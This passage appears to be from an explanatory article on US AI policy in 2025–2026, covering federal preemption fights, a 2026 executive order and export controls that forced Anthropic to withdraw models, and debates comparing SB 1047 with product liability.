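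### What the administration did

At first, people who wanted fewer AI rules got what they had hoped for. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In February 2025, Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

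The administration then tried to stop the states from writing their own rules. Congress can do this through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Developers, especially small ones, have a real grievance if they face 50 different rulebooks. But the ten-year block on state rules that Anthropic opposed in 2025 would not have replaced them with a national standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill that July. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't cancel a state law by order. When Rabois attacked Anthropic in October 2025, he took no position on preemption.

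Rabois stayed close to the administration. He hosted Vance at his home in Miami Beach in March 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Ahead of 2028, Vance Collects Cash, Chits and Contacts*. Asked about the next presidential election, he said he would be "ecstatic" with either Vance or Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

Federal policy changed direction three months later. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models, which returned on 1 July after 19 days. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.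 In October an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as de facto licensing.

In one respect this went further than SB 1047, which never gave officials a say over whether a company could release a model. A developer could also read the bill, work out whether it was covered and estimate the cost, whereas an order that arrives without warning is much harder to plan for. In 2024 Rabois had said approvingly that because Trump consults so many people, "you can never totally predict the output". It is unclear what he thought of the withdrawal of two commercial AI models. The controls did fall on the largest developers rather than on start-ups, including Anthropic, which he had already suggested should close.

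In September 2026 Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar, objected to a system of approvals and argued that product liability should discipline AI companies instead (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). That same month he told CBS News that fears of AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

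The states may also keep their powers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) summed up the prospect for the 2027 rules as "a federal floor, not a ceiling". Under such a law, Congress would set a national minimum and California could still set stricter rules.

Sacks's alternative has much in common with SB 1047, the bill that California's investors fought. SB 1047 also let companies release models without approval and relied on the threat of a lawsuit if they had been careless. But it required a published plan and an audit, which Sacks might well reject. Product liability, however, can be harsher than SB 1047 because the person harmed may not have to prove that the maker was careless. The European Union's new rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, do not require that proof for defective software.
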